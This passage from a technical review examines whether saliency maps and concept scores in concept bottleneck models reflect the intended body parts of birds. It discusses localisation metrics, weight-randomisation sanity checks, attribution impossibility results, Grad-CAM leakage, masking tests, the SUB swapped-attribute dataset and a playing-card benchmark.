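| Energy pointing game, standard CBM on PartImageNet | 0.11–0.20 | 0.07 | about 0.28 |
| Concept location metric, a quarter of the picture marked | 33% | 25% | close to 100% |

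The calculation for the distance pointing game starts from the average bird, which covers 12.4 per cent of its photograph. If the bird is an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, and the software shrinks the photograph to 299 pixels, two random points on the bird are about 60 pixels apart on average. A peak fixed at the bird's centre would have a shorter average distance. If the software crops the photograph instead, the bird looks bigger and the distance could approach 100 pixels.

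The concept trustworthiness score that a map could earn without changing with the concept depends on how the concepts are spread over the body. Of the 112 CUB concepts, 89 describe a particular part. Of these, 37 concern the wing, back, breast or belly, 35 the head and its features, 14 the tail and 3 the legs. A map that always peaked in the middle of the body would score 37/89, or 42 per cent, if its box reached the wing, back, breast and belly every time. A map that always peaked on the head could reach 39 per cent. The box will sometimes miss some of these parts, so real scores would be lower, but a fixed map could plausibly still beat the standard CBM on every network tested. Huang and colleagues' own part-based model scores 63 to 71 per cent on convolutional networks, which a fixed map could hardly match.

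The 40 parts in PartImageNet belong to 11 kinds of object. If a map covers an object evenly, the shares of the map on each of its parts add up to 1, so the average share over all 40 concepts is 11/40, or 0.275. The quarter of the picture used in the concept location metric is twice the area of an average bird, so a map that marked the bird before the background would nearly always include the keypoint.

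Except on the CUB outlines, where any map confined to the bird scores perfectly, the measured scores are mostly worse than those of a map based only on the bird's location. This is odd if the fault is the one Margeloiu and colleagues described, because maps that neatly covered the whole bird would have scored higher. A large part of the relevance, or at least many of the peaks, must lie outside the bird.

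Noise and coarse resolution in the maps are a more likely explanation for much of the shortfall than heavy dependence on the background. Shuffling the backgrounds in Koh and colleagues' test raised concept errors by only about 4 percentage points, and the rise would probably have been larger if the concept scores depended mainly on the surroundings. If so, low localisation scores are weaker evidence against CBMs than they appear, and somewhat stronger evidence against the maps.

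Real models can also produce maps that don't change with the concept. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, Ramachandram (2026) reports that attention maps meant for separate body parts tend to collapse towards the centre of the object, and that pointing accuracy is near chance until the model trains on some keypoints.

A useful control would be to score each map against the wrong parts as well. If the map for a tail concept is as close to the bill as the map for a bill concept, the bill map's closeness is not evidence that the model has learned the bill concept. Furby and colleagues found such a case in a photograph of an elegant tern. The map for "dagger-shaped bill" seemed to mark the right place, but the maps for several other concepts marked the same features. Someone who saw only the first map might have concluded that the model had learned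 the concept properly.

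## Whether the saliency map reports what the network uses

Low localisation scores can come from the model, the map or both. One way to test the map alone is to keep the same photograph and replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. If the map barely changes, it wasn't showing what the network had learned.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests. For the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, block by block from the output towards the pixels, and drew a new map after each step. They randomized their largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. Their main example was a photograph of a junco, a small songbird.

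The label test used new networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. A map that shows how pictures relate to their labels should look different for such a network than for one trained on the correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was randomized. Integrated gradients and input times gradient gave mixed results. The junco's shape remained visible after several blocks were scrambled, and a map showing only the size of each share, without its sign, would have looked little changed. But the signs changed so much that the rank correlation between the original and new signed maps fell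 to zero almost immediately.

The weight test is especially relevant to concept maps because, in Koh and colleagues' design, all 112 concept scores share every layer except the last. The maps for "brown wing" and "brown crown" can therefore differ only because of the last layer's weights. If a method produces the same map when those weights are random, it will probably produce much the same map for every concept. Guided Grad-CAM is such a method, and it gave all six models in CBM-Bench their highest localisation scores on CUB.

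SmoothGrad, one of the three methods in the 2021 bird study, may have a milder form of this problem. *FedXCrop* (2026) randomised parts of a crop-disease model and compared maps for 40 apple-leaf images. When only the final classifier was randomised, the average rank correlation with the original maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.32 only after the randomisation reached deeper blocks. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a more extreme case in SplitLRP, a version of LRP. The rank correlation was still about 1.00 after the last three layers of a VGG network were randomised.

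### How edges get into a map

Some of these maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture and involves no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network that has a single small filter. The filter slides over the picture, its outputs pass through a ReLU, and the score is their sum:

s = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

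The derivative of s at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area they are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same derivative. At an edge some are active and others are not, so the derivative there differs from those at surrounding pixels.

A saliency map can mark an edge precisely even when the network has learned nothing. For example, suppose a row of six pixels has the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and a filter subtracts each pixel from the next one. The filter's outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, so only the ReLU at the edge is active. The derivatives with respect to the six pixels are 0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0, so the map highlights only the two pixels on either side of the edge.

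Methods that multiply the gradient by the input also copy the picture's edges directly into the map. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that this makes maps look similar regardless of the network's weights. Integrated gradients multiply by the difference between the image and a baseline, so Margeloiu and colleagues' maps, which use a noise baseline, should copy the bird's shape less cleanly than maps with a black baseline.

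The bird is often the sharpest object in its photograph, so either mechanism could outline the whole bird regardless of the concept. The maps for "spotted wing" and "dagger-shaped bill" would then look similar even if the model derived each score from the right part of the bird.

### A test that depends on the task and the measure

A saliency map that changes little when the network's weights are scrambled may still be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. Even a random network responds mainly to the digit, so correct maps for a random network and a trained one would mark the same place. ImageNet pictures, which usually show one centred object, could have a similar effect.

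They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use a different part of the picture than a random network does. In one task, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained network and a random one. In another task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. After training, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked only the espresso, whereas the maps for a random network marked both photographs.

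Yona and Greenfeld show these results as example pictures, without an average over many images. But the examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. They also suggest that the original test is too weak to choose between methods, since both methods pass once the task is suitable. CUB photographs resemble the original task more than the espresso task, because each shows one prominent bird. A method might separate the relevant photograph from the irrelevant one and still fail to separate a wing from a head that touches it.

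Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way researchers score the test. One of the usual measures is SSIM, where a low value is supposed to show that the map has changed. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is also close to zero. A method that ignored the network and produced fresh noise every time would thus get an excellent score. Raw gradients are noisy, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good result to this.

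Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, and an area that strongly activates the lower layers will probably still contribute strongly to the output. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for how likely this is. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more to the next unit. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, which has these connections, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, so a correct map should stay similar too.

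Binder and colleagues compared the scrambling results with a different test, in which they blurred the most highly marked regions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and recorded how the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better in this test than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although they did worse under scrambling. Blurred pictures are somewhat unnatural, so this ranking isn't definitive either. Binder and colleagues recommend using scrambling only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all. Integrated gradients pass this check if the comparison keeps the signs.

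Researchers have partly adopted these criticisms. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still scrambles networks from the top down but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. After complete randomisation, one kind of map had a negative rank correlation with the original across image patches, and the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which by itself would look like a clear failure of the test.

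Passing the test doesn't prove that a map is correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes both 2018 checks as necessary but not sufficient. A map could change completely when the weights change and still mark the wrong part of the bird.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a limit that tests on particular networks could not establish. It applies to methods that satisfy both completeness, meaning that the shares add up to the change in score from the baseline, and linearity, meaning that the map of a sum of models is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

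Suppose that someone wants to know how a concept score behaves close to a given photograph, for instance whether it rises or stays flat as the wing gets slightly browner. The theorem has two main assumptions. The models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the photograph and another way further off, which neural networks easily are. And the baseline must not lie entirely within the neighbourhood that the question is about. Under these conditions, any rule that answers the question from the attribution satisfies

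sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is the rule's worst-case probability of recognising a rising score, and specificity is its worst-case probability of recognising a flat one. If the rule just tosses a coin, the two add up to exactly 1.

An invented example with a single feature shows why. Let w be the brownness of the wing, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 0.8 in the photograph. The table gives the "brown wing" scores of three models:

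| Model's score as w increases | w = 0 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.8 (photograph) | w = 0.9 | Share of the wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, then stays flat from w = 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stays at 0, then rises from w = 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Rises to 1 at w = 0.6, then falls | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With one feature, completeness fixes the share at 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 for all three models, even though making the wing slightly browner would leave the score unchanged in the first model, raise it in the second and lower it in the third. A rule that labels a model "rising" with probability q when the share is 0.6 is right about the second model with probability q and about the first with probability 1 − q, and these add up to 1. The problem remains with more pixels, because if a score is the sum of a separate function for each pixel, integrated gradients give each pixel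 the share it would get on its own.

A share of zero can be just as misleading. If a fourth model's score rose to 1 and then fell back to 0 at exactly w = 0.8, the wing would get no share, even though the score was changing steeply there. So if a map for leg colour leaves the leg unmarked, the score may still depend on the leg.

In this example, the wing's share correctly gives the drop in score, 0.6, from replacing the wing with the baseline. With a noise baseline, this means replacing the wing with noise, which is unlikely to be the comparison a birder has in mind. When parts of the image interact, the share no longer matches the drop. In the earlier example, where the score multiplies a wing pixel by a head pixel, the wing's share was 0.5, but removing the wing lowered the score by 1.

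The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients are uninformative for every trained network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found results close to chance in experiments on images. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because it is not complete. The gradient gives the slope at the photograph but can't predict the effect of a larger change, such as turning a brown wing black.

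The theorem also does not limit what one can learn by running the model again. Evaluating the three models at w = 0.7 and w = 0.9 distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods satisfying the usual axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions. This is another reason not to treat agreement between methods as confirmation.

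A different limit applies when features occur together, as brown wings and brown heads might. Two equally accurate networks could then rely on different parts, one mostly on the wing and the other mostly on the head. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable across the models and complete all at once. "Complete" here appears to mean that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that shares add up. So even a perfect map of one trained CBM might not apply to another trained on the same photographs.

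### Features that carry information from elsewhere

Grad-CAM has an additional problem because it stretches a coarse grid over the photograph. The resulting map is only correct if features in the upper left of the grid, for example, describe the upper left of the photograph.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested whether saliency maps show what a network uses, using a VGG network that could not use the bottom 24 per cent of the picture. To block that part, they permanently set the weights from the lowest nine rows of the network's final grid of 14 by 14 cells to zero. The network still included the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures, compared with 90.4 per cent for an unrestricted version.

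They then made images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part, and measured how much of each map Λ lay in the unseen part as ‖Λ_unseen‖ / ‖Λ‖, where ‖Λ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Grad-CAM scored about 0.22 and Grad-CAM++ about 0.29, although a correct map would score 0. An even map would score 0.49, so the methods mostly marked the visible part.

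Grad-CAM can highlight places the network doesn't use because it applies one weight to each whole feature map. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with a value of 1, and the score depends only on the upper one. The gradients are 1 and 0, and their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by 0.5, so it marks them equally. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives 1 for the upper cell and 0 for the lower one.

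This error probably doesn't affect most of the bird maps. Many networks, including the ResNet-50 in CBM-Bench, average each feature map over the grid before computing the concept scores. The gradient is then the same in every cell, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map.

But HiResCAM had another problem in the experiment, which averaging does not remove. It correctly left the unseen part of the picture blank, but it also left much of the rest blank, for a total of 61 per cent of the picture. The network could use more than half of this blank area, because the remaining cells of the grid contained information from pixels well below their own position.

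The receptive field of a feature is the set of pixels that can affect it. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) calculated receptive fields for networks commonly used in prototype models, which classify a picture by comparing its parts with parts of training pictures. VGG19 had the smallest average receptive field, which still covered about 70 per cent of the image. Many of those pixels may have only a slight effect, but a feature in a cell over the bird's head can in principle represent the wing, unless the designers choose a network with a small receptive field.

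Prototype models usually explain their predictions with maps of this kind. The best known, ProtoPNet, learns a set of feature vectors called prototypes, each taken from one place in a training photograph. For a new picture, it computes the similarity between a prototype p and the features z in every cell:

sim(p, z) = log((‖z − p‖ + 1) / (‖z − p‖ + ε)), with ε a small positive number

The highest similarity counts towards the class score, and the grid of similarities, stretched to the size of the image, is the saliency map. A user might see a box around the bird's head next to a picture of a training bird's head.

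Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed on CUB that ProtoPNet can give high similarity scores to image parts that don't look alike to a person. They added noise too faint for a person to notice, and ProtoPNet then found a bird's-head prototype on the stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head. It still classified the pictures correctly. In a second experiment, they trained ProtoPNet with heavily compressed JPEGs for half of the species. When they replaced a compressed test picture with the uncompressed original, the similarity dropped sharply, though the two looked almost the same. The network had evidently learned to use the compression artefacts, and its maps gave users no useful sign of this.

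In the stomach experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added noise only to the patches they wanted to affect. The result therefore shows that two patches can have similar features without looking alike, and leaves open whether the features came from elsewhere in the picture. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested that directly, also on CUB:

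1. They found the most active prototype in a photograph and drew the usual box around the brightest tenth of its map.
2. They changed only pixels outside the box, with an algorithm that searches for the changes that weaken the prototype most.
3. They measured how far the box moved and how much the activation fell, as a share of its original value.

Changing pixels outside the box reduced the prototype's activation by 75 per cent in one printed example and moved the box in others, so the prototype does not depend only on the pixels in the box. All four types of prototype model were affected to some degree. Models built on VGG16 were less affected than those built on a ResNet, probably because VGG16 has a narrower receptive field. The algorithm looks for the most damaging changes, so the test shows that distant pixels can affect the activation, but not how much they do in ordinary photographs.

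The problem can be partly fixed. Sacha and colleagues also ran each training picture through the network a second time with everything outside the marked area hidden, and penalised any difference between the two maps. This penalty and random masking of the training pictures together made the maps more stable, but the second run lengthened training by about 40 per cent. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) instead trains the deep layers to keep the spatial pattern of the shallow ones, whose features depend on smaller areas of the picture.

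Vision transformers can move information even further. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) describes how patches of nearly uniform background can hold information about the image's class. A common remedy is to give the network extra slots, called registers, for such information. Without an effective remedy, a map could mark a patch of empty sky because the network stores information about the bird there. This may be one reason transformer-based CBMs did no better than chance in the localisation tests by Huang and colleagues.

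### What a map of the whole bird supports

Suppose a map for "brown wing" covers the whole bird. If it is a plain gradient map, tiny changes to pixels all over the bird would change the score. If it comes from integrated gradients, the marked pixels affect the score at some point between the baseline and the photograph, perhaps only in images that look nothing like a bird. If it is a Grad-CAM map, features all over the bird raised the score, but some of those features may describe the wing. None of these maps shows that the score would stay high if the wing were black, as one would expect if the model ignored the wing.

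A whole-bird map is stronger evidence of a fault if sound models, which use only the wing, rarely produce one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of models that use the whole bird produce whole-bird maps, and that 60 per cent of models that use only the wing do too. If the two kinds of model were initially equally likely, seeing such a map would raise the probability of a fault from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent. If only 10 per cent of sound models produced such maps, the probability would rise to 90 per cent. We can't estimate the real percentages from the 2021 study, because it has no maps from a model known to use only the wing. Its whole-bird maps are a good reason to test the models further, but they don't establish that the wing scores come from the wrong place.

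## Removing or replacing the body part and watching the concept score

If a "grey forehead" score depends on the forehead, removing the forehead from the photograph should lower the score. This test needs no saliency map, so a fault in the attribution method can't affect the result. Huang and colleagues tried it on one photograph with a standard CBM. The model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4 per cent for the whole bird, and still 82.7 per cent after they removed the head.

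The Grad-CAM map for this score was brightest on the bird's underside, so the map and the test both indicate that the head mattered little. But this is a single photograph that Huang and colleagues use as an illustration. Their larger experiment, on ten groups of concepts, compares two versions of their own part-based model.

A score can survive the removal for two different reasons. The model may ignore the forehead altogether, or it may use the forehead when it is visible and fall back on the rest of the bird when it isn't. Class-level labels encourage such a fallback, as they do for legs hidden in grass. An invented example shows how repainting the part would separate the two:

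| Source of the "grey forehead" score | Whole bird | Head removed | Forehead painted red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belly only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forehead if visible, otherwise belly | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Forehead only | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### Changing everything except the part

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?*, turned the test round. They kept the pixels that define a concept and altered the others. If the score depends only on the concept's own region, no change elsewhere should affect it. The final version of the study, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, calls the measure locality leakage, which is a separate matter from the leakage of class information. For a picture x and k concepts, it is

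(1/k) Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|,

where x′ can be any picture that matches x inside the region of concept j. Nobody can try every x′, so the team used a search that repeatedly nudges the outside pixels in whichever direction changes the score most.

They ran it on synthetic pictures with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a square or a triangle. The shape in one position gave no information about the shape in another, so the networks could not learn to predict one from another. Networks with three to seven layers all learned the concepts perfectly. Yet locality leakage was at least 0.4 for every network and dataset, and above 0.9 for all the seven-layer networks. With seven layers, the search could therefore change a confident prediction of "square" to a confident prediction of "not a square" without changing the square.

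Greater depth seems to be the main cause. Seven-layer networks still reached 1.0 when the team held the number of weights or the size of the receptive field constant. Independently trained seven-layer models also scored 1.0, which rules out joint training as the cause. Early stopping, weight decay and adversarial training did not produce both perfect accuracy and low locality leakage. In the 2024 version, however, Raman and colleagues reported that deleting the smallest weights and retraining for one epoch gave high accuracy and low locality leakage.

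The maximum in the formula makes this a worst-case measure, which can be high even if the outside pixels hardly matter in ordinary pictures. Suppose a score is the value of one wing pixel plus 0.001 times the sum of 1,000 background pixels. Random changes of ±0.1 to the background pixels mostly cancel and typically shift the score by about 0.003. If all the changes have the same sign, the score shifts by 0.1. Raising every background pixel by 1 shifts it by 1.

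*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* acknowledges that the search can produce pictures unlike any real one, so it adds a penalty for large changes to the original. It reports that even with a strong penalty, some slightly altered pictures had high locality leakage. This shows that the concept scores are fragile, but not that they normally come from the wrong part of the image.

### Masks on different parts of the bird

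For CUB, Raman and colleagues hid parts of the photograph instead of searching for the worst change. In the 2024 version they used circles with a radius of 3.3 to 16.6 per cent of the picture's width, and compared three kinds of mask:

- A full mask hides everything within the circle around the part's annotated centre.
- A closest mask hides only those pixels in the circle that are nearer to this part than to any other.
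- A random mask is a circle centred at a random place.

Full masks changed the concept scores much more than closest or random masks did. Raman and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on neighbouring parts, so that hiding the neck, for instance, affects the predicted crown colour. But a full mask also hides more pixels than a closest mask, and a random circle often lands on the background, so full masks could have had the largest effect just because they covered more of the bird.

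The final version makes a fairer comparison. It applies the closest rule with a radius of up to 30 per cent of the picture's width, and measures how much a concept score changes when the mask covers the concept's own part and when it covers an unrelated part. The team also ran this test on their synthetic shapes and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls:

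| Data and model | Average change from hiding the concept's own region | Average change from hiding another concept's region |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes, seven-layer CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| COCO, seven-layer CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CUB, seven-layer CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |

The model in the first row has a locality leakage of 1.000, the worst possible value, but its masking results are close to ideal. When a shape is hidden, a model has to give the same score whether the shape is a square or a triangle. If the two are equally common, that score will be off by 0.5 on average, which is exactly the change the team measured. Hiding a different shape hardly changed the score. In ordinary use, then, this model took each concept from the right place. A CEM had a lower locality leakage of 0.724, but hiding the wrong shape changed its scores by 0.355, almost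 as much as the 0.380 from hiding the right one. The two tests can therefore rank the same models in opposite orders, and masking is the better guide to what a model normally uses.

On CUB, hiding the named part changed the concept score only about 5 per cent more than hiding an unrelated part. If most wing scores came from the wing, the gap should be much wider. The result does not seem to depend on the masks being black, because masks in the average colour of the training pictures gave a similar pattern.

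The small size of both changes is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two kinds of mask. The team infer from the small changes that models can still predict concepts well after the part is gone. But the average covers all 112 concepts, most of which are absent from any given bird and already score near 0. If nine in ten are absent and stay near 0, the average change would be only about 0.1 even if every other score fell from 1 to 0.

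A further check on tail colour and tail shape used only predictions with at least 75 per cent confidence, although these may include confident predictions that a concept is absent. Even large masks did not change these predictions much. The largest circle covered about 28 per cent of the picture, more than twice the area of an average CUB bird, though a circle centred on the tail may leave the head visible. The team suggest that the model infers tail colour from another part of the bird, such as the chest, and may have learned to do so from photographs in which something hides the tail.

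### Deleting the part for label-free models

In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a deletion test on label-free CBMs. They drew boxes around body parts in a sample of photographs and asked GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, which concepts were present. For each concept that was present, they set every pixel in its box to zero and compared the concept score before and after.

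On CUB, the original label-free CBM kept 87 per cent of its concept score on average. VLG-CBM, a version that learns from automatically drawn boxes, kept 90 per cent. On photographs of other animals, these two models kept 94 and 99 per cent. Jeon and colleagues' own model, which they trained to localise concepts, kept 79 per cent on CUB.

These percentages make the deletion look less effective than it was, because Jeon and colleagues first pass the scores through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0, which is evidence neither for nor against the concept, becomes 0.5. The original label-free CBM lost 0.11 on average, so its typical score must have fallen from about 0.86 to 0.75. Before the sigmoid, this is a fall from roughly 1.8 to 1.1, or about 40 per cent. The same rough calculation gives a fall of about a third for VLG-CBM. Most of the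 evidence for a concept still seems to have come from outside the box, but the part mattered more than the figure of 87 per cent suggests.

### Why a blank patch needs a control

Covering a bird's head with a black disc produces an image unlike any photograph in CUB, so the patch itself may affect the score, as the fills in LIME can. It might lower a score that never depended on the head, or it might cover a brown crown and raise the score for "black crown". Alshami and colleagues left masking tests out of CBM-Bench because such tests can introduce artefacts.

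The usual remedy is to place a control mask of the same size and colour elsewhere in the picture. The two masks are equally unnatural, so a difference between their effects is more likely to come from what they hide. The control should cover another part of the bird. If it covers only sky, a larger effect from the head mask might just show that the concept score depends on how much of the bird is visible.

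In the forehead example, removing the head lowered the probability by 3.7 points. If an equally large mask on the belly lowered it by 30 points, the score would depend mostly on the belly, as the Grad-CAM map suggested. If the belly mask also lowered it by about 4 points, the evidence might be spread over the bird, or either part might be enough on its own. If the belly mask had no effect, even the small drop for the head would suggest that the score depends somewhat on the head. Huang and colleagues report no such control for this photograph. Jeon and colleagues' main results also lack one, since they compare models with one another rather than the effects of equally large boxes in different places.

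The masks on unrelated bird parts come closest to this control. Their areas differ, since a belly mask covers more pixels than an eye mask. But each part is the named part for some concepts and an unrelated part for others, so these differences should partly even out.

The lack of a control matters less when the score hardly moves than when it drops a lot, because the strange patch could more easily explain a large drop. To explain the forehead result, the patch would have to raise the score by about as much as losing the forehead lowered it. This is possible, but it would be a coincidence in any one photograph.

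One could also avoid strange pictures by using only real ones. The final version of Raman and colleagues' study includes a measure called locality intervention, which compares a photograph with others that have the same label for a concept and records the largest difference in that concept's score. On CUB and COCO, this difference fell to 0.14 once the training data included half of the available concept combinations. However, a model that recognised the species and inferred its concepts from that would give every brown-winged species a high "brown wing" score, so it would do very well on this measure without using the wing. Detecting such a model requires images in which the wing doesn't match the rest of the bird.

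### Birds with one attribute swapped

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, made pictures with this kind of disagreement, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Asking an image generator for one is not enough, because the generator tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Their generator, FLUX, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. The team changed the process as follows:

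1. They start two pictures from the same noise. One prompt asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown and the other for any bird with a yellow crown. For harder changes, such as feather patterns, the second prompt names a species that has the attribute.
2. At each step, the generator predicts which noise to remove from each picture. Where the two predictions are similar, the method replaces both with their average, and elsewhere it leaves them alone.
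3. The averaging covers the whole picture at first and gradually stops, so the two birds share a layout but can differ in detail.
4. The team discard the second picture.

The team made 500 pictures for each pairing of a species and an attribute. A second AI model checked whether the new attribute was visible, and the team kept the 50 pictures the model was most confident about. People then checked 40 pictures per attribute, and the team dropped any attribute that failed in more than a tenth of them. The finished set has 38,400 pictures of 33 species, with 32 attributes and 768 pairings. Seventeen of the attributes are among the 112 concepts researchers usually train CBMs on.

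SUB gives each model two scores:

- S⁺ is the share of pictures in which the model predicts the new attribute, here the yellow crown.
- S⁻ is the share in which it does not predict the removed attribute, here the blue crown.

Neither score means much alone. One CBM that Bader and colleagues trained separately for each concept had a perfect S⁻ of 100 per cent but an S⁺ of 0.39 per cent, because it predicted almost nothing. If a model predicted all attributes equally often regardless of the picture, its two scores would add up to 100 per cent.

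People scored 94.0 and 96.8 per cent. The independent CBM scored 40.8 and 51.6 per cent and the joint one 34.3 and 54.0, though both were about 97 per cent accurate on the concepts in real CUB photographs. In 2026, Alshami and colleagues ran SUB on the six models in CBM-Bench. The last column below is 100 minus S⁻:

| Model | Predicts the new attribute, S⁺ (%) | Omits the removed attribute, S⁻ (%) | Still predicts the removed attribute (%) |
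|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 28.3 | 61.2 | 38.8 |
| CEM | 32.6 | 52.3 | 47.7 |
| Minimal CBM | 32.9 | 58.9 | 41.1 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 33.9 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| Stochastic CBM, amortised | 33.9 | 52.1 | 47.9 |
| Stochastic CBM, global | 30.7 | 51.1 | 48.9 |

All six models detected the new attribute in about a third of the pictures or fewer, and they predicted the removed attribute more often than the new one. This pattern would appear if the models inferred the crown's colour from the rest of the blue jay, but not if they were just bad at detecting attributes in general.

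Bader and colleagues' conclusion that the predictions are not grounded in the target concepts is a little too strong. A model that predicted attributes from the species alone would predict the removed attribute nearly every time, but these models did so in only 39 to 50 per cent of pictures. Either the new crown changed many of their predictions, or generated pictures lower the scores in general. Testing the same models on generated blue jays with ordinary blue crowns would help to separate these explanations, as a second mask does in a deletion test. The published tables compare SUB with real photographs instead.

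Results also vary between training runs and types of label. The CEM in the 2025 study did much better than the one in the table, with scores of 45.7 and 87.2 per cent. When Bader and colleagues trained an independent CBM on instance-level labels, it predicted the removed attribute in 26 per cent of pictures, compared with 48 per cent for the model trained on class-level labels. This is consistent with the suspicion that models trained on class-level labels learn to infer concepts from the species. But the instance-level model also detected the new attribute less often, in 33 per cent of pictures, so part of the improvement came from predicting fewer attributes overall.

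### A fault in the model, whatever the map

SUB provides the strongest evidence that the problem lies in the models themselves. When a model predicts a blue crown on a bird with a yellow one, something other than a blue crown must have produced the score, and the test uses no attribution method. The masking results on CUB support the same conclusion. Better saliency maps would therefore not remove the problem that Margeloiu and colleagues suspected in 2021.

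These results don't show that the 2021 maps are correct. Neither test identifies which other pixels contribute, so the maps could still exaggerate some areas or miss others. The tests also used different models from the 2021 study, so they can't confirm any particular map from it.

SUB's pictures could also help test the maps. If a model still predicts "blue crown" for a blue jay with a yellow crown, a correct map should attribute much of the prediction to other parts of the picture. A map that marked only the crown would probably be wrong, despite its excellent localisation score.

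## Playing cards and chest X-rays: maps when concepts occur separately

Most of the models that failed the masking and swapping tests had learned from CUB's class-level labels. In 2024, Furby and colleagues tested whether this kind of data, rather than the CBM itself, caused such failures. They kept the usual design and training methods and changed only the pictures and labels.

### Three sets of playing cards

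Each picture shows three playing cards in a row on a random background, and the cards vary in size, rotation and position. The concepts are individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the class is the hand's rank in the game Three Card Poker, such as a pair or a flush. Every card labelled as present is visible, unlike the legs of many CUB birds. There are three datasets of 10,000 pictures each:

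- Random cards draws any three cards from the full pack of 52, so knowing one card gives almost no information about the others.
- Poker cards contains each type of hand equally often, so some combinations recur. Only 48 different straight flushes exist, for example, and they fill 1,166 training pictures.
- Class-level poker cards uses only 11 cards and one fixed hand per class, just as CUB's class-level labels give each species one fixed set of concepts.

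The six fixed hands are:

| Class | Cards in every picture of the class |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2♥, 3♥, 4♥ |
| Three of a kind | 4♣, 4♦, 4♠ |
| Straight | 3♥, 4♣, 5♦ |
| Flush | 4♦, 6♦, 9♦ |
| Pair | 5♣, 5♦, 10♥ |
| High card | 4♠, 5♦, 10♥ |

On all three datasets, the CBMs' concept accuracy was above 99.9 per cent.

### Maps that found the right card

Furby and colleagues drew the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and measured

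share = positive relevance on the named card / positive relevance on all three cards.

A map with equal relevance on each of the three cards would score about 33 per cent. The share excludes relevance on the background, so it only measures how well a map distinguishes one card from the other two.
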